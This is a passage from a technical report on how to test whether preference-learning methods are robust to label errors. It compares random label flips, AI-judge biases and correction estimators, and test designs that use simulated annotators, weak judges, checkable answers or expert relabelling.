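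Most preference datasets come with a test split from the same labellers as the training data, so errors in the test labels affect the most common measure of reward accuracy. The problem is much less serious for synthetic noise. If an experimenter flips only the training labels, a model that learns the added errors scores lower on the test split. Natural errors are in both splits, so a model can score higher by learning the systematic ones. A held-out split is therefore a better test of robustness to added errors than to errors already in the dataset.

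### Win rates from an AI judge

A win rate doesn't depend on the dataset's test labels, but it does depend on the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Applied to win rates, $q_1$ is the probability that the judge recognizes a true win for the model being tested, and $q_0$ is the probability that it recognizes a true loss. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the expected measured win rate is

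$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

If the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, so that $q_0 = q_1 = 1-e$, the formula is the same as for random test errors. Measured win rates then move towards 50% but never cross it.

If the judge favours one side, the measured win rate can fall on the wrong side of 50%. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.7 would report a win rate of 54% for a model that really wins 40% of the time.

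Judge errors can bias comparisons of robust methods because these methods may change the features that judges favour. Suppose two methods each truly win 50% of comparisons against the same opponent. One writes long answers, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of its wins and 70% of its losses. The other has unlearned the length bias and writes short answers, and the judge correctly identifies 70% of its wins and 90% of its losses. The judge would report win rates of 60% for the first method and 40% for the second, although they are equally good.

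### Gold reward models and circular evaluation

A gold reward model can inherit errors from its training data. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the original preference pairs from TL;DR and HH. If the crowd workers who labelled those pairs favoured long answers, the gold reward model probably does too, and that preference then counts as correct. This is acceptable in an experiment that adds errors to the labels and measures how well training recovers the gold reward model's preferences. Such an experiment provides little evidence about whether a method would correct the crowd workers' own errors.

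That model also controlled the filtering and scored the answers. This circular set-up can make a method look good because it favors the same kinds of answers as the scorer. The risk also exists when separate but related models do the filtering and scoring.

The problem is milder in PrefCleanBench, by Yeh and Li, because the scoring model was not one of the six reward models that voted on the labels. But it was not fully independent of those models or the data. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built it by further training an existing Skywork reward model on HelpSteer2, as they describe in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. One of the six voting models is also from the Skywork series, and HelpSteer2 is one of the four datasets that the benchmark cleans.

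Two further results suggest that these links don't explain the ranking. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with QRM, a reward model closely related to one on the committee, and with OffsetBias, which has no close relative there. Removing the rejected pairs came first on all four datasets under OffsetBias but on only two under QRM, the opposite of what we would expect if the links were driving the results.

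The other result is that, on HH and HelpSteer2, GPT-4o did not favor models trained on data it had cleaned itself, even though Yeh and Li gave it the same scoring prompt for cleaning and judging. Against models trained on the original data, those models won or tied only 49% of the time on HH and 47% on HelpSteer2, compared with 71% and 75% for models trained on data the committee had cleaned. GPT-4o's cleaning had a higher rate than the committee's only on UltraFeedback, by 2.5 points on 200 prompts, which could easily be chance.

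These checks can't rule out a bias that all the models share, such as favoring long answers. Judges can also overrate models that share their mistakes, so Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates.

### Relabelling and adjusting for length

The most direct remedy is to relabel the test set, which works if the new labellers don't share the original labellers' bias. Yeh and Li mention a similar step in RewardBench, the manual removal of incorrectly labelled pairs. But removing doubtful pairs can leave mostly clear cases, on which methods differ least.

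Comparing the reward accuracy of two models only requires relabelling the pairs they rank differently. When both models rank a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 1,000 pairs, and after relabelling those 150, model A is right on 90 and model B on 60. A's accuracy on the full set is then 3 percentage points higher, whatever the correct labels for the other 850 are.

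Length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, correct for one bias, the judge's preference for longer answers. The method fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the evaluated model, the difference in length and the prompt. It then calculates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. In the earlier formula for a judge with a length bias, $\sigma(\Delta + b)$, this means estimating $b$ and removing it. With $b = 1$, a model whose answers are longer but no better would win 73% of the time before the adjustment and 50% after it.

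The length adjustment assumes that any effect of length on the verdict is bias. If some answers are longer because they cover more of the question, the adjustment also removes part of a real advantage. It also doesn't correct for the judge's other biases, such as a preference for confident wording.

### Using the judge's known error rates

A more general correction solves the equation for the measured win rate to find the true one:

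$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classic estimator of prevalence under measurement error. Rogan and Gladen published the estimator, now named after them, in 1978 for medical screening tests. The evaluator estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a smaller set of comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled.

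Lee and colleagues tried this on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human-labelled pairs for calibration. The raw win rates were off for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to confirm many of the leads that papers report for robust methods.

The judge also has to be fairly accurate for the correction to be worthwhile. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognizing wins and losses must be right at least 85% of the time. Below that, ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels directly is more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though the stronger ones came closer.

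Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of a small calibration set by using constrained maximum likelihood. The method estimates how often a single model fails, for example by giving an unsafe answer. It finds the failure rate and the two judge error rates that together make all the observed labels most probable. The judge's error rates must stay within limits calculated from the human-labelled answers, which prevents implausible estimates when there are few human labels.

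On two real datasets, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing estimators. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

But the limits introduce some bias if they exclude the judge's true error rates. The researchers analyzed a simplified version with fixed values instead of limits and showed that this bias persists however much data the evaluator collects. They also showed that if 5% of answers are failures, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed detection rate.

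The researchers didn't test the method on win rates. In principle, an evaluator could count a loss to the opponent as a failure and estimate the judge's error rates separately for comparisons where the tested model's answer is longer and where it is shorter. This would account for any bias the judge has about length without assuming that length has no value.

All these estimators treat the human labels as correct. If the people who label the calibration set also favour long answers, the correction moves the result towards their bias and can make an unbiased judge's verdicts worse.

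### Which comparisons survive

If the judge has the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ for two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$. Any judge that does better than chance therefore preserves the models' order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the rates differ between models.

Fiedler had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. The first model, Gemma 3 12B, was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, Qwen 2.5 7B. But for one of the judges, $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table shows that judge's results for Gemma's lead:

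| Estimate | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction that assumed equal error rates made the error much worse, because dividing by $J$ magnifies any mismatch. Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels for each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to reduce sampling error. Only its estimate put the right model clearly ahead, though it overstated the lead.

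Small measured differences between models are unreliable even with a better judge. On mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the same judge's error rates for them did not differ significantly. Its raw verdicts still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends that studies report the judge's error rates for each model and make weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models.

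For robust preference learning, this favours comparisons with a large gap between methods whose answers are similar in length and style. A gap of 20 or 30 points after heavy random flipping is unlikely to come from the scoring alone, unless the methods' answers look very different to the judge. A two-point lead on the labels as published could easily come from the scoring. A comparison is also fairly safe when a known bias works against the winner. If a judge favours long answers and the method with shorter answers still wins, its true lead is probably larger than the measured one. Readers need the average length of each method's answers to check this.

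## Which test designs come closer to real errors?

A robustness test needs wrong labels and a way of knowing which ones are wrong. Random flips provide both but lack the patterns of real errors. Published labels have those patterns, but usually nobody knows which labels are wrong. Several designs try to come closer to combining realistic errors with knowledge of which labels are wrong, and each involves a different trade-off.

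### Adding errors with a pattern

The smallest change to the usual recipe is to keep adding errors but choose the pairs less evenly. Some studies make flips depend on the score difference or, like *Learning Where It Matters*, on length. One formula can combine several patterns. Let $\Delta$ be the true lead of the longer response, and let annotator $j$ prefer that response with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta + b + b_j}{\omega}\right)$$

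As in the earlier formulas, $\omega$ is the annotators' uncertainty and $b$ is a length habit, which they all share here. The new term $b_j$ is how far annotator $j$ departs from that habit. An experimenter can raise $b$ while lowering $\omega$ to keep the noise rate at 20%, and see when each method starts to fail as more of the noise becomes systematic.

This design requires little more than random flipping does, apart from a gold reward model to supply $\Delta$. It can show that a method fails under a particular pattern of errors, but not that real labellers make errors in that pattern. The formula may also happen to suit the method being tested, as it did in the FA-DPO experiments.

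The experimenter also needs correct labels to start from. For the FA-DPO experiments, Xu and colleagues dropped UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, but the missing pairs are the close ones, where real labellers err most. For the RLTHF experiments, a different Xu and colleagues instead reversed the 25% of HH labels and 20% of TL;DR labels that a model disagreed with. They used the result, rather than the original human labels, as the reference in all their experiments. DPO improved more with the altered labels than with the originals, so the reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced. But any habit the model learned from the annotators now counts as correct.

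*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) illustrates how adding errors to labels that are already noisy can fail to measure the harm wrong labels do. In one of its experiments, performance improved as the researchers added noise. They suggest that the original labels were very noisy and that the extra noise kept the model from fitting quirks in them.

### Simulated annotators

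In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) imitated a pool of human annotators with 13 AI judges, which combined different language models, prompts and examples. To imitate people's inconsistency, they also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. In this report's terms, the training labels contain both natural noise from the AI judges and uniform synthetic noise from the flips. The researchers left out the flips when scoring models, since uniform noise shouldn't change how the models rank.

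The researchers then checked whether methods ranked the same with simulated labels as with human ones. The table shows the four methods they trained on both kinds of preference label. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels, in both cases against text-davinci-003. Gains are relative to the model before preference training.

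| Method | Simulated: win rate | Gain | Human: win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 46.8 | +10.1 | 55.1 | +10.8 |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by a reward model | 45.0 | +8.3 | 50.7 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration (training on such choices) | 41.9 | +5.2 | 45.7 | +1.4 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | 36.6 | −0.1 | 37.9 | −6.4 |

The order is the same, although the gains differ by up to 6 points. The paper's headline rank correlation of 0.98 drops to 0.94 without models such as GPT-4, which the researchers evaluated but didn't train. They didn't train DPO on the human labels, and none of the methods was a robust version of DPO. The result is encouraging for comparisons between very different methods, but it doesn't show that simulated annotators can correctly rank DPO variants whose scores are a few points apart.

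Flipping 25% of the labels probably made the simulated annotators more erratic than people. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation contradicts the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 26% for the simulated annotators without flips and 43% with them. If every annotation independently departs from the more common verdict with the same probability, a probability of 20% produces the 26% disagreement rate. Flipping 25% of the labels raises that probability to 35%, which produces the 43% rate. By the same calculation, flipping about 11% of the labels would have matched the 35% rate for people.

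When the researchers optimized harder against a reward model trained on human labels, the win rate rose at first and then fell, because the reward model's scores are an imperfect guide to quality. The added variability in the simulated annotators' labels still reproduced this important effect, while labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. The effect was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the label flips, though flips alone also seemed to produce it.

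Simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000 pairs, compared with about $300 for crowd workers. They are better for comparing methods than for training a model to release. When people judged the results, the model trained with PPO won 43% of comparisons using the simulated labels and 50% using labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. Before preference training, the model won 44%.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI judges can replace human annotators, simulates bias more explicitly. In one setting, each annotator's wrong labels come from a mixture that gives personal tendencies twice the weight of the dataset's overall label frequencies. Another setting adds a shared bias by choosing one wrong label per item in advance as a distractor. A preference pair has only one wrong label, so a version for preference learning would have to vary which pairs annotators get wrong, as $b$ and $b_j$ do.

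### Degrading what the labeller sees

Another way to create errors is to make the labeller's task harder. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani did this with images in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (June 2026). They damaged CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, fog, lost contrast and other effects, had four image classifiers label the damaged pictures, and picked one classifier's label at random for each picture. The original label is the reference. The experimenter chooses the type and severity of damage, so the cause of the errors is known and the noise rate, which ranged from 8% to 75%, can be adjusted.

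The researchers compared their labels with an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers labelled undamaged pictures. They matched the two by noise rate and trained on undamaged pictures in both cases. The table shows some of the test accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

| Source of errors | Noise rate | Standard training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
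| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Imperfect classifiers | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

At the two lower noise rates, the source of the errors made little difference. At about 48% noise, Co-teaching beat standard training by 2.5 points when the errors came from imperfect classifiers, but trailed it by 16 points when they came from damaged pictures. Matching the noise rate therefore isn't enough, even when both sets of errors depend on the image. DivideMix's results are harder to interpret because it was well behind standard training even at 11% noise but came first on CIFAR-10N. Its settings may have been poor.

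Islam and colleagues explain the failures partly by wrong labels that fit the damaged pictures and so have a low loss, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Co-teaching also failed when it trained on undamaged pictures. Their other explanation, that a network can learn a concentrated error as if it were a rule, fits better. Pixel noise made the classifiers answer "frog" so often that only 24% of the pictures labelled as frogs were frogs. Once a network has learned such an error, the wrong labels have a low loss, so Co-teaching keeps them.

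The researchers also compared the labels with human uncertainty as recorded in CIFAR-10H, which shows how people's answers were spread over the classes for each picture. They measured total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At about 19% noise, the distance was 0.21 to 0.25 for damaged pictures and 0.30 for the older benchmark. At about 48% noise, the distances were roughly 0.5 and 0.74. Mild damage came closest to the human answers, but the people in CIFAR-10H saw undamaged pictures, so the comparison supports the realism of mild damage more than that of severe damage.

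For preference data, an experimenter could show an AI judge only the first 100 words of each response, use its verdict as the noisy label, and treat its verdict on the full text as the correct one. This resembles a hurried annotator who doesn't finish reading a long answer, and a shorter cut-off would presumably produce more errors. The method requires only two AI verdicts per pair. But if the judge is biased even when it reads the full text, its biased verdicts would count as correct, and the experimenter would still have to check that the resulting errors resemble those people make.

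### A weak judge with a stronger reference

A weak AI judge makes real mistakes even when its input is undamaged, and experts or a stronger model can supply the reference labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models with at most half a billion parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had them label the rest. On HH and its two parts, these small judges matched 63% to 69% of the human labels. They then trained larger models on the human labels, on a judge's labels, and on a judge's labels weighted by its confidence.

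A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. These are the average win rates over HH, TL;DR and UltraFeedback:

| Labels | OPT-13B: DPO | OPT-13B: rDPO | Qwen2.5-14B: DPO | Qwen2.5-14B: rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.4 | 56.3 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Weak judge | 57.9 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Weak judge, weighted by confidence | 60.3 | 62.7 | 75.6 | 77.3 |

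With the weak judge's unweighted labels, rDPO did no better than DPO, even though about a third of the HH labels differed from the human labels. With confidence weighting, rDPO beat DPO by about two points. The size of that lead is uncertain because each result comes from a single run and much of rDPO's improvement with OPT-13B comes from a 14-point gain on TL;DR.

Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons between methods in the same row. Before preference training, each model learned to imitate the responses its labels marked as winners, so worse labels can produce a weaker opponent that is easier to beat. Using the same opponent for every row would avoid this problem.

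Galatolo and Beloucif added a useful control to a similar test on HH. They compared models trained on labels from a small automatic labeller (a probe) with models trained on the original labels and on random ones, and four people judged the answers. With DPO, the probe's labels did worse than the original labels but better than random ones. With IPO, they did better than both, winning 76% of the time against the original labels. These figures are rough because the study used only 250 response pairs for six comparisons, or about 40 each.

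It is also useful to vary the number of judge-labelled pairs, because more data reduces the effect of scattered errors but not of a consistent bias. Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human-labelled image pairs and added between 3,000 and 98,000 pairs labelled by Qwen. DPO's score rose from 21.71 to 21.82 with 8,000 added pairs, then fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. A bias in Qwen's labels could explain DPO's decline, but Pham and colleagues suggest that the larger sets also contained worse data.

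A study of this kind should report exactly how it prompted the judge. When Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, changed only the output format, from a structured object to a single symbol, the same judge repeated its verdict on only 47% of 500 pairs. Of the 149 verdicts that switched from one response to the other, 146 moved in the same direction, so a seemingly minor choice can create a systematic error.

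### Tasks with checkable answers

A program can compute the reference label for two answers to a mathematics or programming problem if exactly one is correct. The experimenter samples two answers to each problem and keeps the pairs that meet this condition, which is 48% of them if the model has a 60% chance of solving each problem. People or a weak judge then label these pairs without seeing the solution. Every label that favours the incorrect answer is a real error, even if all labellers make the same one. A method also can't score higher by learning the labellers' habits, because the test labels don't reflect them.

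Reference labels cost almost nothing when the questions have known answers, so the main expense is collecting the noisy labels. Even so, studies of robust preference methods seem to have made little use of this design. Fiedler used such questions to measure AI judges' errors, but didn't train models on the judges' verdicts.

The design can't test errors about tone, taste or how much detail to include. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divided its human-verified pairs into objective ones, whose labels were uncontroversial, and subjective ones, and measured how well other labelling methods reproduced the human labels in each group. As a compromise for ordinary conversations, a robustness test could use the objective pairs as its reference and report results for the subjective ones separately.

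### Several labels for each pair

If several people have labelled the same pairs, an experimenter can train on one person's verdict and test on the consensus. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, four datasets with several human or AI verdicts per pair. They train on the share of votes for each response instead of a single label. Comparing a robust method with plain DPO trained on vote shares would show how much of the information lost in single labels the robust method recovers.

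*ResponseRank* (2025) uses the single-label design on MultiPref. It trains on one of each pair's four annotations, drawn at random, and tests on the majority verdict. Each new seed draws different annotations, so the natural errors vary between runs, which wouldn't be possible with only one label per pair. The study drops ties, which make up about 26% of the annotations.

Datasets that identify their annotators allow further tests. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators was and gave less weight to the unreliable ones. This improved on DPO for two language models. Most annotators received a high reliability score. Some of the smaller group with low scores may have been careless, but others may have had unusual tastes. The study evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, so the result doesn't show whether the method recovered the annotators' consensus.

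An annotator's own vote shouldn't count towards the consensus used to check it. If annotators err independently on 20% of pairs, comparing one annotator with a three-person majority that includes their own vote gives a measured error rate of only 16%. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this in an audit of HelpSteer3 by holding out one annotator and keeping the pair only if all the others agree. With two others, the measured rate in the example would be 24%, and the reference would be wrong on 6% of the pairs kept. In real data, the pairs kept would also be easier than average.

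The published data may already lack many of the errors that the experimenter wants to study. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This filtering makes sense for a training set, but it removes many natural errors. A consensus also can't reveal mistakes that most annotators share, and it requires three to five times as much labelling as a single annotation per pair.

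### Experts as the reference

Expert labels can reveal some of the mistakes that crowd workers share. MultiPref has labels from two crowd workers and two experts for each of its 10,461 pairs, so an experimenter could train on the crowd labels and test on the expert ones. Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and on another 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called a tie. Both rates are probably higher on the remaining pairs, which are harder.

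However, the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. The crowd and the experts also disagreed no more often when the two models that wrote the responses were close in overall quality. Their disagreements may stem more from what each group values than from how hard the pairs were, so it would be too strong to call every crowd label that contradicts an expert an error. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. An AI judge may therefore be a poor substitute for experts when testing whether a method has overcome the crowd's errors.

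Most datasets have no expert labels, but relabelling a test sample is affordable. Crowd labels for AlpacaFarm cost about 30 cents each, so three votes on each of 2,000 pairs would cost around $1,800. Experts would cost more. Yeh and colleagues relabelled 160 HH pairs, a sample that was useful for finding wrong labels but is too small to rank methods. If two methods rank 15% of the test pairs differently, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 160 pairs and 0.9 with 2,000.

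A relabelled sample can also make added errors more realistic. An experimenter could sort its pairs into six groups, by whether the choice is close, middling or clear and whether the longer or shorter response is better, and measure the error rate in each group. Estimating all six rates to within five percentage points takes about 1,800 pairs. The experimenter can then flip reference labels in a larger dataset at the rate measured for each group.

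### Real errors and random flips at the same rate

Testing whether random flips predict results on real errors requires both kinds of error on the same pairs. Suppose 10,000 training pairs have both real labels and trustworthy reference labels, and the two disagree on 2,400 pairs. One copy of the dataset keeps the real labels. The other uses the reference labels, with 2,400 of them flipped at random. Flipping 2,400 of the real labels instead would leave about 36% of them wrong, rather than 24%.

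The third copy also starts from the reference labels, but its flips match the real error rate at each margin. An invented example shows how the copies differ:

| Pairs | Number | Real errors | Random flips | Flips matched by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, shorter response better | 2,000 | 1,200 | 480 | 800 |
| Close, longer response better | 2,000 | 400 | 480 | 800 |
| Middling margin | 3,000 | 600 | 720 | 600 |
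| Clear margin | 3,000 | 200 | 720 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

All three copies have a noise rate of 24%. Only the real labels contain a group in which most labels are wrong, namely the close pairs in which the shorter response is better.

The researcher trains every method on each copy with several seeds and tests the models on held-out pairs with reference labels. The main result is each method's gain over plain DPO on the same copy. Suppose a method gains 6 points with random flips and 4 with flips matched by margin, but loses 1 with the real labels. The gain shrinks by 2 points because errors move to close pairs, and by another 5 because of patterns the margin doesn't capture. Those 5 points may reflect a length bias or other causes, such as topics the annotators didn't understand.

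The margins should come from a source that doesn't use the real training labels, such as ratings by the reference annotators. Training on the unaltered reference labels also helps, because it shows how much each method reduces performance when there is nothing to correct.

Several seeds are necessary because the comparison combines the noise of four results, from two methods on each of two copies. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the change in a method's gain has a standard deviation of 3 points. Five seeds reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, which is enough to detect the total drop of 7 points in the example, but not the first 2 points of it.

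Changes in the ranking of methods also need careful interpretation. In Jha's data, switching from crowd to expert labels typically moved the gap between two models by 2.6 points. Jha estimates from this that at least one model would change place 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten. A comparison of ten methods is therefore likely to show some reshuffling even if real and random errors affect the methods in the same way. Training on a second set of random flips would show how much of the reshuffling is due to chance.

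One workstation could complete the 120 runs (six methods, four sets of labels and five seeds) in about six days at the speed Cho and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter model. The reference labels would probably cost more than the computing, since three crowd votes for each of the 10,000 training pairs come to $9,000 at AlpacaFarm's price. Using MultiPref would avoid that expense, but its two experts agree on only about 5,200 pairs, including ties.

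Wei and colleagues made this kind of comparison for images with CIFAR-10N. In preference learning, Pham and colleagues came close by comparing Qwen's labels with 20% random flips, but they did not include a copy of the data with flips matched by margin.

### Why random flips are still useful

If a method does badly on real labels, the cause may be the method, the labels or a programming mistake. Random flips help tell these apart because the researcher knows the added error rate and can check the results against theory. For example, rDPO with an assumed flip rate of zero should reproduce DPO exactly. If each label is flipped with 20% probability and rDPO is set to that rate, it should recover the preference probabilities of the unflipped labels, given enough data.

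If reward accuracy stays far above 50% when half the labels are flipped, the program is probably using the original labels somewhere, perhaps in a filter. Such mistakes are hard to notice on real data, where nobody knows what the accuracy should be.

Random flips are a sensible first test, because a method that assumes random flips and still fails on them probably has a fault. But a weak result on this test shouldn't rule out a method designed for other kinds of error, as Co-teaching's results on CIFAR-10N showed.

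| Design | Source of errors | Reference label | What it can show | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | chance | label before flipping | whether a method works as derived | almost none | Cho and colleagues |
| Patterned flips | formula for margin, length or annotator | label before flipping | whether a chosen pattern defeats a method | a gold reward model | Xu and colleagues (FA-DPO) |
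| Simulated annotators | AI judges plus random flips | human majority | whether large differences between methods carry over to human labels | about $6 per 1,000 pairs | Dubois and colleagues |
| Degraded input | models that see damaged items | label of the undamaged item | effects of errors with a known cause and an adjustable rate | several labelling models | Islam and colleagues (images) |
| Weak judge | a small AI judge | human or expert label | how methods handle one judge's real errors | reference labels | Afzali and colleagues |
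| Checkable answers | people or an AI judge | computed answer | effects of real errors, including shared ones, on factual tasks | labelling the pairs | Fiedler (judges only) |
| Several labels | individual annotators | consensus of other annotators | effects of individual errors, but not shared ones | three to five labels per pair | *ResponseRank* |
| Expert relabelling | the original labellers | expert verdict | effects of errors that the experts don't share | expert time | Yeh and colleagues |
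| Same noise rate | real labels and two kinds of flips | any trusted source | whether random flips predict results on real errors | reference labels for all pairs, many runs | Pham and colleagues (in part) |
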